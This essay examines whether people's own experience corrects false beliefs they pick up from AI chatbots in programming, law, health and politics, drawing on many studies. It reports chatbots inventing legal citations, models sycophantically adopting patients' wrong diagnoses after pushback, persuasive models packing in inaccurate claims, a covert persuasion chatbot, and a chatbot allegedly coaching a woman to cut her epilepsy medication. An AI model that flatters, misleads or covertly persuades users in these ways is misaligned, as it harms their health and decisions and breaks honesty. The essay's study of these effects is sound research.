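He and colleagues add that their measures miss many defects and do not show how easy the code will be to maintain. The earlier research they review is mixed on maintenance. One study of an AI coding tool found that projects became more complex in the long run, while a controlled experiment found that other developers had no extra difficulty building on code written with AI help. Public projects may get even less scrutiny than this company's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place.

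### Repairing the output without correcting the belief

People may not learn from an error even when they see it at once. Suppose a chatbot writes a program to check that two payments add up to a bill, and tells the programmer that the computer will add the amounts exactly. The programmer tries payments of 0.10 and 0.20 against a bill of 0.30, and the program reports a mismatch because most programming languages store such decimals only approximately. The programmer pastes the result into the chat, the chatbot rewrites the program to count in whole pence, and the check passes. A programmer who doesn't read the change still believes that computers add decimals exactly. In their next program they may test the same faulty method with 0.25 and 0.50, which computers do store exactly, and see it work.

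Coding agents can fix errors before the user sees them, because they run their own code, read the error messages and try again. Suppose an agent writes 100 small programs, of which 30 fail at first and 20 have a security hole. The agent repairs the 30 failures, but the 20 holes remain. The user sees only 100 working programs and may conclude that the agent rarely makes errors. The user is right to trust that the programs run, but may also trust that they are secure, which nobody has tested.

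When the opponents in the Delaware case pointed out the errors, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day. It removed the quotation marks around the invented statements of law but kept the statements. It still cited one decision for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a personal financial stake in it. The decision was about using company money for personal benefit and contained no such principle. A day later, the lawyer insisted that the authorities were real and supported the arguments. Vice Chancellor Will ordered the lawyer to explain why the false statements had stayed in. The lawyer may have believed the statements or may only have been defending the client's position.

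Getting caught doesn't always stop people from relying on the same source. In an appeal described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer's first brief cited six cases that don't exist, and the opposing lawyer noticed. The lawyer replied with more fake cases and called the earlier ones citation or formatting errors. In a later brief, the lawyer acknowledged "a serious error" but included still more fake cases. The filings contained 23 fake citations in total.

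Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who each appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, one of them in four cases within 30 days. They may have made some of these filings before hearing about their first error. She also reports that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can give inaccurate results. A judge's order is hard to misread or forget, so it is likely to correct that belief. But the lawyer may learn only that chatbots invent cases, and keep trusting their summaries of real ones.

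### A quick test that nobody has to take

Whether experience corrects a false belief depends on the particular claim and how it is tested, so the domain is only a rough guide. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest AI models sometimes needlessly conceded points in a legal brief. A lawyer can discover an invented case in a minute, but a client who loses because of a needless concession may never learn why. A programmer learns at once whether the code runs, but gets no such immediate signal if they wrongly believe that the AI saved them time.

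The domain still matters, because it affects who applies the test. A computer tries to run every line it reaches, whether or not anyone doubts the code. A lawyer has to decide to look up a citation, and the opposing lawyer has more reason to do so than the one who found the case useful. Outside work, many false beliefs, such as the wrong date for a medieval battle, could be checked just as quickly, but nobody has a reason to check them.

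## Which false beliefs about health does experience leave alone?

People usually care whether medical advice works, so false beliefs about health seldom survive just because nobody checked the result. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a sore throat to gargle with cider vinegar. They will notice whether their throat gets better, and it nearly always does within a week or so, with or without the vinegar. Their recovery is therefore little evidence that the vinegar works.

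How well experience corrects a health belief depends largely on the condition it concerns.

| What the belief is about | Example of a false belief | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate effect | This allergy tablet won't make you drowsy | Drowsiness within hours |
| An illness that passes by itself | Vinegar cures a sore throat | Recovery, with or without vinegar |
| A silent long-term condition | Beetroot juice can replace your blood pressure tablets | Nothing, perhaps for years |
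| Prevention | Your child doesn't need the measles vaccine | Usually no measles, because most other children have had the vaccine |

Experience is good at correcting beliefs about immediate effects. Someone who falls asleep at their desk after taking an allergy tablet learns that the tablet may cause drowsiness, and can check when they take the next one. People who get frequent headaches have usually treated some and left others alone, so they tend to know whether a painkiller helps. But quick feedback can be dangerous. A person with a nut allergy who believes a chatbot's claim that a sauce contains no nuts may discover the error within minutes and need an ambulance.

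### Getting better anyway

Most minor illnesses end without treatment. People also tend to take a remedy when they feel worst, which is when a passing illness is about to improve anyway, so they credit the last remedy they took even if it had no effect.

Conditions that come and go without ending, such as back pain or migraine, mislead people in a similar way. Suppose a person's back pain is 2 out of 10 on a random half of days and 6 on the rest, and they use a heat patch only on the bad days. The next day, their pain will be 2 half the time and 6 the other half, so it never gets worse and often improves, even though the patch does nothing. This is regression to the mean, in which an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by one closer to the average because chance helped to make the first one high. It also affects readings from instruments. Someone whose blood pressure averages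 145 may get a reading of 160 on a stressful day, start drinking beetroot juice, and see 147 a week later.

Some people also feel better because they expect to, which is called the placebo response. Suppose 60 in 100 people with a certain ache improve within a week if they do nothing, 70 in 100 if they take a dummy pill, and 70 in 100 if they take a herbal capsule. The capsule is better than doing nothing, but no better than the dummy pill. Users who say the capsule works for them may be right that taking it helped but wrong to credit the herb. That mistake could matter if they later relied on the herb to treat an infection.

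To see whether a treatment worked, a patient would need to know how the same illness would have gone without it, which they can't observe. Comparing different colds gives only weak evidence. Suppose that 80 per cent of colds clear up within a week and that someone takes a useless pill for eight of their next ten. There is a 36 per cent chance (1 − 0.8²) that at least one of the two untreated colds will last longer than a week. If it does, the pill will very probably look effective, even to someone who keeps perfect records.

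### Sixty-four recoveries and no effect

Psychologists use contingency, written Δp, to measure how much an outcome depends on a possible cause. For a treatment, Δp is the recovery rate among people who took it minus the rate among people who didn't. Suppose 100 people fall ill, 80 of them take a pill that does nothing, and 80 per cent of each group recover.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Total | Recovery rate |
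|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 64 | 16 | 80 | 80% |
| Did not take it | 16 | 4 | 20 | 80% |

The recovery rate is 80% both with the pill (64/80) and without it (16/20), so the contingency is zero and the table gives no reason to think the pill works. But the pill looks successful because four times as many people recovered with it as without it. Also, 68 of the 100 cases fit the belief that it works, since 64 people took the pill and recovered and 4 went without and stayed ill. If only 20 had taken the same pill, it would have impressed few people, because there would have been 16 recoveries with it and 64 without.

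*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reviews twenty years of the group's experiments on this mistake. Participants typically play a doctor and see the records of 40 or 50 fictitious patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether they recovered. The drug makes no difference, but participants often rate it as effective. Their ratings are higher when 75 per cent of patients recover than when 25 per cent do, and higher when most patients take the drug than when few do. People give extra weight to the patients who took the drug and got better.

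Matute and colleagues suggest that recovery without treatment helps to explain why some conditions attract dubious remedies. Back pain often goes away by itself, and in the United States alternative practitioners provide 40 per cent of primary care for it. People seldom use alternative medicine for conditions that rarely improve without treatment.

People can be misled as much by watching other people's results as by their own. In one experiment, some participants chose which patients got a drug, while others only watched the same sequence of treatments and recoveries. Both groups overrated the drug to a similar degree. A user who asks a chatbot what happened to other people who tried a remedy could also overrate it without ever taking it, especially if the answer describes only people who took it.

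It is particularly hard to learn from experience that a harmless remedy doesn't work. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014) had participants decide whether to give each patient a new drug, which had no effect on recovery. For one group of participants, the drug always gave patients side effects, and for the other it never did. Participants gave the drug without side effects more often, so they saw fewer untreated patients recover and believed more strongly that the drug worked. A chatbot that avoids risky suggestions may thus recommend the kind of remedy that people are least likely to recognize as useless, such as a vitamin tablet.

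Participants judge an ineffective drug much more accurately when they try to test it instead of trying to cure everyone. Those who learned that the best test was to give it to about half of the patients correctly judged that it made no difference. People who believe a false warning need to do the thing they avoid more often, such as sitting in row 13 if they think it brings bad luck. Sick people have good reasons not to run such tests, and someone in pain is unlikely to skip every second dose of something that seems to help.

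More experience should eventually correct the illusion. When Matute and colleagues simulated a simple learning process, its estimate of the drug's effect rose at first and then fell towards zero as cases accumulated. But participants still overrated the drug after 100 cases. Someone who catches two or three colds a year would take more than thirty years to have 100.

These participants judged invented patients over a few minutes, with every record in front of them. The link to real health beliefs is less clear. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* notes that people's beliefs about alternative medicine are consistent with their own estimates of how often people recover with and without it. Misjudging those recovery rates could have produced the beliefs, but people could also have adjusted their estimates to fit what they already believed.

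### When a false belief hides a true one

A false belief can also make it harder to learn something true. In *The dark side of cognitive illusions*, Yarritu, Matute and Luque (2015) showed 147 students the records of 100 patients with a fictitious disease. Seventy per cent of patients recovered, whether or not they took medicine A. One group of students saw records in which 80 per cent of patients took the medicine, and the other saw records in which 20 per cent did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group rated its effectiveness at 65 and the second at 48, though it had no effect.

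All the students then saw the same 100 further patients. Half of these took medicine A together with a new medicine, B, and 90 per cent of them recovered. The other half took nothing, and 70 per cent recovered. Medicine B therefore worked, but the students who believed more strongly in medicine A gave B an average rating of 67, and the others gave it 74.

The difference is small, and Yarritu and colleagues could not tell whether strong faith in A had lowered the ratings of B or weaker faith had raised them. The students had also formed their belief by watching patients rather than by taking advice. Still, the same thing could happen to someone who takes supplements on a chatbot's recommendation and later adds a treatment from a doctor. If they improve, they may give the supplement some of the credit. The experiment suggests that using an ineffective remedy alongside proper treatment can teach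 people to undervalue the treatment, although many see no harm in combining them.

### Conditions that give no sign

High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so people who replace their tablets with beetroot juice will probably feel the same. If the tablets had been making them dizzy, they will feel better. Suppose the tablets halve the risk of a stroke, from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent. After ten years, about 82 of 100 people who stopped taking them will have had no stroke, compared with about 90 of 100 who continued. To those 82, ten years of experience will seem to support the juice. About half of the 18 who had a stroke would have had one even with the tablets, and no one can tell which half.

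When prevention works, the only sign is that the illness doesn't occur, which can also suggest that prevention was never needed. Yarritu and colleagues give the example of someone who refuses vaccination in a city where everyone else is vaccinated. That person stays healthy because the disease can't spread, and concludes that it was never a real danger.

When a false belief puts someone at risk of a rare but severe event, the first evidence against it may come too late to help. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports a lawsuit in which a family blames OpenAI for the death of a woman who stopped taking her epilepsy medicine, alleging that ChatGPT coached her to do it. People with epilepsy can go weeks or months between seizures, so someone taking too little medicine may have no sign of it until a dangerous seizure.

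Cancer treatment can involve a similar delay. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with a slow-growing leukaemia. In 2025 an AI system convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse, so he refused it. His son contacted two doctors whose study the AI had cited, and they told him that the AI was wrong. Riley still refused, and by the time he changed his mind the treatment could no longer save him.

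### What chatbot users conclude about their symptoms

How often people get false health beliefs from chatbots is a separate question from how long those beliefs last. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of chatbots as a source of medical advice for the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with symptoms and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person should consider. The 1,298 participants, all British adults, each worked through up to two scenarios. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

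Given the full text of a scenario, the models on their own named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than they did. Chatbot users chose the right course of action less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

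In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. A patient's own account usually contains most of what a doctor needs. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Users also overlooked good answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations or more, but they suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which about a third were right, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

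Two participants in a trial sent a chatbot very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. This did no harm because the symptoms were invented, but a real patient who got the second answer would have had no other answer to compare it with. The advice might also have seemed reasonable, since many people lie in a dark room until a migraine passes.

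Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and today's models are much stronger. The researchers expected newer models to score better on medical tests but were unsure whether people using them would do better too. The trial also did not measure whether participants kept their mistaken ideas, because it ended with a questionnaire after they had answered.

*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports that a fifth of the answers in a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (Simon Fraser University, 2026) reports that six chatbots, when asked common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. All three conditions have links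 to stem cell treatment, and experience would be a poor guide to whether that treatment works. Children with autism or cerebral palsy usually gain skills as they grow, so parents who paid for an ineffective treatment could easily see progress afterwards. Decline in Alzheimer's disease is uneven, so a few good months after an injection could look like a result of the treatment.

### Asking again until the chatbot agrees

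Patients sometimes come to a chatbot with their own diagnosis, and the chatbot may adopt it. Manoranjan and colleagues tested nine AI models on 1,391 medical cases. Each model read a description of the symptoms and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. Another AI model, playing the patient, then insisted three times on a particular wrong diagnosis without mentioning any new symptoms. On average, the models ended up ranking the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2 per cent of conversations, and in 32.1 per cent when that diagnosis was plausible.

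The models were most easily persuaded by patients who claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed, as Joe Riley believed of his complication. They accepted these patients' diagnosis 43 per cent of the time. Some models accepted a disease that the researchers had invented, and Gemma-3-27B, a free model from Google, did so half the time.

The strongest models in the test were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which at the time were the free versions of two of the most popular assistants. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis in 10.7 per cent of conversations and an invented disease in 0 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7 and 2.8 per cent. Pushback could also do damage when the model didn't agree with the patient. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of conversations with a patient who pressed a plausible wrong diagnosis, usually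 to a third condition. Across the nine models, the leading diagnosis changed 65 per cent of the time when a patient expressed mild doubt without suggesting an alternative.

A patient who keeps objecting to a correct diagnosis can end up with a different one, and may think the chatbot has reconsidered the evidence. On exam-style cases, the two strongest models each lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy this way. Real conversations could go better or worse, because the patients were simulated and described their symptoms in more clinical detail than most people would, and because the researchers switched off the models' ability to reason at length before answering.

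### How many people ask, and what they check

Health is one of the most common topics people ask chatbots about. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million conversations shared by volunteers in the United States, found that about one in ten was mainly about health. In a March poll, KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, found that 32 per cent of adults had asked an AI system about their physical or mental health in the past year. In its June poll, it found that 29 per cent did so at least monthly, up from 17 per cent two years earlier.

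In the March poll, 92 per cent of those who had asked AI tools about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, though only 19 per cent were very satisfied. Sixty-nine per cent trusted the tools to give reliable health information, compared with 18 per cent of people who had not used them for this. People may trust the tools because they have had good answers, or they may use them because they already trusted them.

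Users' satisfaction with a chatbot's health advice is weak evidence that the advice was right. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about minor symptoms, and 95 have something that will pass while five have something serious. A chatbot that told everyone not to worry, without reading the symptoms, would be right 95 times out of 100. The five it misled would eventually discover the error, but the other 95 would have good reason to trust it next time.

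People also seem confident that they can spot mistakes. KFF (2026) did not test this ability, but it found in June that 69 per cent of those who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true from false information, compared with 51 per cent of those who used it less often or never.

### Where correction does happen

People do get evidence strong enough to correct many false health beliefs. A blood test can show within a day that a supplement has not cured someone's anaemia, and a home monitor can detect high blood pressure that causes no symptoms. Clinicians also correct patients, although they sometimes learn the wrong lessons themselves, as in the pneumonia clinic. In KFF's March poll, 58 per cent of people who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

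Forty-two per cent of adults who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor. Among adults under 30, 36 per cent had asked and 21 per cent had asked without following up, which is more than half of the young users. Many of them surely had nothing that needed a doctor. But people whose symptoms have gone are less likely to make an appointment, so doctors will tend to hear about the advice that seemed to fail. They have less chance to correct a patient who believes in a useless remedy because the illness passed.

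Symptoms can add to a person's false beliefs before a test corrects them. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. Bromide poisoning can cause paranoia, and he arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had noticed that something was wrong but misidentified the cause. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, when the normal maximum is 7.3. He stayed in hospital for three weeks.

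When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none made the same mistake. As chatbots improve, people may get fewer false beliefs about health from them than from the sources they would otherwise use, such as advertisements, relatives and social media. Chatbots would then do good even where experience doesn't correct false beliefs. Some users have no better source available. In a West Health and Gallup survey described by HealthDay (2026), 27 per cent of people who had recently used AI for health information said they had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14 per cent said they couldn't pay for one.

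Whether AI advice is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Bean and colleagues' control group named relevant conditions better than the chatbot users did, but they were mostly using good websites, in a country with a well-known public health website. No group in that trial relied on social media or on nothing. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google offered to 5,960 American adults through its health app, compared three chatbots with one another. Clinicians rated the conversations with all three as similarly safe. The two designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment covered more of what mattered, and their users more often felt ready for the visit. If those users ask their doctor better questions, the doctor has a better chance of correcting their false beliefs.

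No study seems to have followed people for months to see whether false health beliefs they got from AI systems lasted. Google's researchers surveyed users immediately after the conversation. *SymptomAI* (2026), a study of an AI system for assessing everyday symptoms, comes closer, because its questionnaire covers people's final diagnosis, how certain they are of it and what they did afterwards. But a person's diagnosis doesn't show whether they still believe something false that an AI system told them. To find out, researchers would have to record what people believed straight after the conversation, ask them again months later, and compare them with people who had heard the same false claim from another source. For now, the evidence that such beliefs can last for months comes from cases like that of the man who ate bromide, which came to light because they ended badly.

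## What corrects a false political belief?

The effects of a false political belief fall mostly on other people, often years later, and are mixed with the effects of everything else that governments and markets do. Patients who wrongly stop taking their tablets, by contrast, run the risk themselves. How well experience can correct a false political belief depends on the kind of belief.

| Kind of belief | What a chatbot might say | What would test it |
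|---|---|---|
| A prediction of a dated event | Parliament will reject the bill on Thursday | Thursday's vote |
| A fact about the present or past | Crime rose by a fifth last year | Official statistics, if the person looks them up |
| What a policy caused | The new tax closed the town's shops | A comparison with similar towns that had no such tax |
| A conspiracy claim | Statisticians are faking the unemployment figures | Documents or witnesses, which a believer may dismiss |
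| A value | Equality matters more than freedom | No outcome alone |

Experience best corrects false predictions about events with a set date. If a chatbot says that a bill will fail on Thursday and it passes, the person knows by Friday. But the prediction has to be definite. "The government is in trouble" fits almost any news, and even Tetlock's experts, who had put numbers on their forecasts, often argued afterwards that they had nearly been right. A correct forecast is also weak evidence for the theory behind it. Someone who falsely believes that a minister takes bribes may predict that the minister will resign by spring, and be right only because the minister falls ill.

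Experience can also correct false beliefs about practical election facts, but sometimes too late. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots gave American voters wrong information about voting before the 2026 midterm elections. Someone who has the wrong closing time for a polling station finds out when they arrive and it is closed, but someone who wrongly believes they aren't allowed to vote stays home and gets no such correction.

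Conspiracy claims are harder to correct because the evidence against them usually comes from the people they accuse. If a chatbot says that statisticians fake the unemployment figures, the official figures can't count against the claim, and the lack of a whistleblower could mean either that the secret is well kept or that there is no secret. A chatbot can make this worse by explaining away contrary evidence, as one did for the user who brought it articles about AI consciousness. But conversations with AI have also weakened conspiracy beliefs.

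Feedback can't settle a disagreement that is purely about values. Two people can agree about how much a tax raised, who paid it and how many shops closed, and still disagree about whether it was fair. But most political opinions rest partly on factual beliefs, which can be false. For example, someone may support free university tuition because a chatbot told them that it would cost almost nothing.

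### How little one person sees

Most people cannot directly observe the facts that political arguments depend on. Suppose a chatbot says that crime affects 12 people in 1,000 each year, when the true figure is 10. A person who hears about every crime against 200 friends and neighbours would expect about 2.4 cases a year if the chatbot were right and 2 if it were wrong. Someone who started out 90 per cent sure of the chatbot's figure would need about 120 years, on average, to become only 10 per cent sure. Looking up the statistics would take a minute, but the person has to think of doing it and then trust the statistics.

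The effects of a policy are even harder to see. Suppose a country raises its minimum wage, and over the next year unemployment rises from 5.0 to 5.4 per cent while interest rates go up and a large trading partner falls into recession. If unemployment would have reached 5.6 per cent without the increase, the higher wage saved jobs. If it would have stayed at 5.0 per cent, the higher wage may have eliminated some. Nobody can observe what would have happened that year under the old wage, whereas a person with frequent headaches can at least treat some, leave others alone and compare the results.

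Local experience can mislead people about a policy's effects. A café owner who lets a waiter go after a minimum-wage rise sees the lost job, but no one can trace the extra meals that better-paid workers buy across town to the policy. Economists try to get round this by comparing neighbouring regions with different wage laws, using records of thousands of employers. The café owner knows their results only through reading or hearing about them, just as a chatbot's user knows the chatbot's claim. Correcting this kind of belief therefore nearly always means accepting one source's word over another's.

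### What a mistaken vote costs

Scarce feedback matters more when people lack strong reasons to look for the truth themselves. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters lack such reasons because one vote almost never decides an election. Suppose a million other people vote, and the number who choose candidate A is equally likely to be anything from 450,000 to 550,000. The chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is about 1 in 100,000. If the worse candidate's victory would cost a voter £1,000, a false belief that leads them to vote for that candidate costs them about a penny on average. If a false belief leads them to overpay by £1,000 for a used car, they lose the full amount.

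Downs used this to explain why voters know so little. The economist Bryan Caplan went further in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), arguing that many voters are sure of themselves and wrong in the same direction, because some beliefs are pleasant to hold and being wrong does the holder almost no harm. Voters who merely lacked information could stay unsure, and their mistakes would tend to cancel out. Caplan's main evidence was a 1996 survey in which the American public was much more likely than economists to blame the country's economic problems on things like immigration and foreign aid. The comparison assumes that economists are usually right when they disagree with the public, an assumption Caplan defended and his critics have questioned.

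Voters may also care about more than their own £1,000. If the worse candidate would cost each of a million people that sum, the total loss is £1 billion, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing it is an expected loss of £10,000. A public-spirited voter therefore has a good reason to check their beliefs before voting. But this doesn't give them any feedback afterwards, because they see only the government that won and can't compare it with the one that lost.

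A more direct objection is that people do notice what governments do. They buy food every week, wait for buses and hospital appointments, and drive over potholes. If a chatbot wrongly says that prices have stopped rising, the next few shopping bills will show otherwise. But the bills don't show why prices rose, so people may notice a hardship and still blame the wrong cause. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that American voters have punished the president's party for droughts and floods. If a chatbot blames high food prices on a new import rule when the real cause was a bad harvest, every expensive shopping trip will remind the person of the rule.

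Some false political beliefs do considerable harm to the people who hold them, because people also act on them outside the polling booth. A person who wrongly believes that the government is about to abolish a savings scheme may take the money out early and pay a penalty. If the scheme is still there five years later, the mistake is obvious. Someone who wrongly believes that a new law has ended their right to a benefit also loses money, but because they never apply, they don't find out that they were entitled to it.

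### How far AI conversations change political views

Experiments with AI suggest that information can change political opinions more than it should if Caplan were wholly right that people hold on to views they enjoy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, lasting nine minutes on average, with a model that was trying to persuade them. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

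Facts and evidence worked best. A model told to focus on them was 27 per cent more persuasive than one told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Using personal information about the participant added less than one point.

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81 per cent of 466,769 claims to be accurate, but the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate, or roughly one false claim per conversation. The most persuasive conversations contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, or six or seven false claims. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A person who changes their mind about a policy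 may therefore also pick up several false beliefs from the many claims they are given.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues of the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, more than a typical political advertisement achieves. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that support hardly changed among people who already agreed with the chatbot. Experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland followed a similar design. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of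 them to keep to the facts.

The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, said the results count against the idea that people ignore facts that conflict with their political identity. The results fit Downs better than Caplan, since people who had not bothered to look for evidence paid attention when they were shown it. But the participants lost little by changing a number on a screen, and they accepted false evidence as well as true. Rand also warned, in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

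*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than every human group, but their advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to messages of human length at human speed. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These impressions therefore gave people little indication of which new beliefs to doubt.

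All these participants knew they were in a study, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. In ordinary use, persuasion seems much weaker. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening, one group's version argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

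Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, those shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. One reason for the gap is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. But even for people who saw the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity doesn't explain the whole gap. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained discussion. They also cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting in the last week of September 2026. People who aren't looking for political answers probably pick up far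 fewer false political beliefs from chatbots than the large experiments would suggest.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which 8 to 40 per cent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question.

### How quickly the effect fades

A false political belief can disappear even if nothing that happens to the person tests it, because people forget what they heard and keep hearing other things. Several research teams have measured how much of an AI system's influence on participants remained weeks or months later, and two of them also followed people persuaded by other humans.

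The closest comparison is in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). Some of the study's 5,198 participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case from experience. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.363 points and the video by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196.

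| Experiment | What changed people's views | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, a side experiment | A chatbot that was positive about social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | AI conversations on British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | AI conversations on presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
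| Chen and colleagues | AI conversations on immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues | A video of a teacher | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | AI conversations on British policies | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Conversations with human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5% |

Views that come from an AI system seem to fade at much the same rate as views that come from people. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI systems' effect was larger at first, and at least as large a share of it remained.

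Other brief treatments fade quickly too. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat with a bot that explained how Republicans think made Democrats feel warmer towards them, but most of the effect was gone within a week. The paper notes that the effects of conversations between real supporters of the two parties had also faded by a three-month follow-up. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an effect of 0.8 per cent one week after people talked with the model about party preferences.

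In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about fifty people discussed moral questions with a chatbot that tried to change their judgements. Two weeks later, the change was at least as large as it had been straight afterwards. The experiment was small, and the two-week result was only just statistically significant. If the finding holds up, people may keep a new moral judgement better than a new opinion about a policy. Neither would count as a false belief unless it rested on a false factual claim.

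### What a month's follow-up can show

Rand told The Star that evidence of any effect after a month is comparatively rare in social science. A month is long enough to show that participants did more than give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but too short to show how long the remaining effect will last. If 40 per cent of an effect remained after one month and it kept shrinking at the same rate, only 1 per cent would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 2026 experiments found 14 per cent remaining after a median of ten months, and even the bottom of their margin of error, 0.4 points out of 12.9, is 3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and different people, but it suggests that most of the influence fades early and a small remainder lasts much longer than the first month would lead one to expect.

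Follow-up surveys also lose people. Only 3,412 of Chen and colleagues' 5,198 participants answered the second survey. Researchers can check whether the people who dropped out differed between the groups, but they can't see what those people believe.

Estimates of persistence also depend on how researchers measure it. The soundest method is to compare the randomly assigned groups again at the follow-up. Another is to check whether the people who changed their minds most on the day of the experiment are still furthest from their old view. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) uses this second method and warns that it captures change from any source. If some participants changed their minds because the survey's questions made them think, and the change lasted, the method would count it along with the AI's effect.

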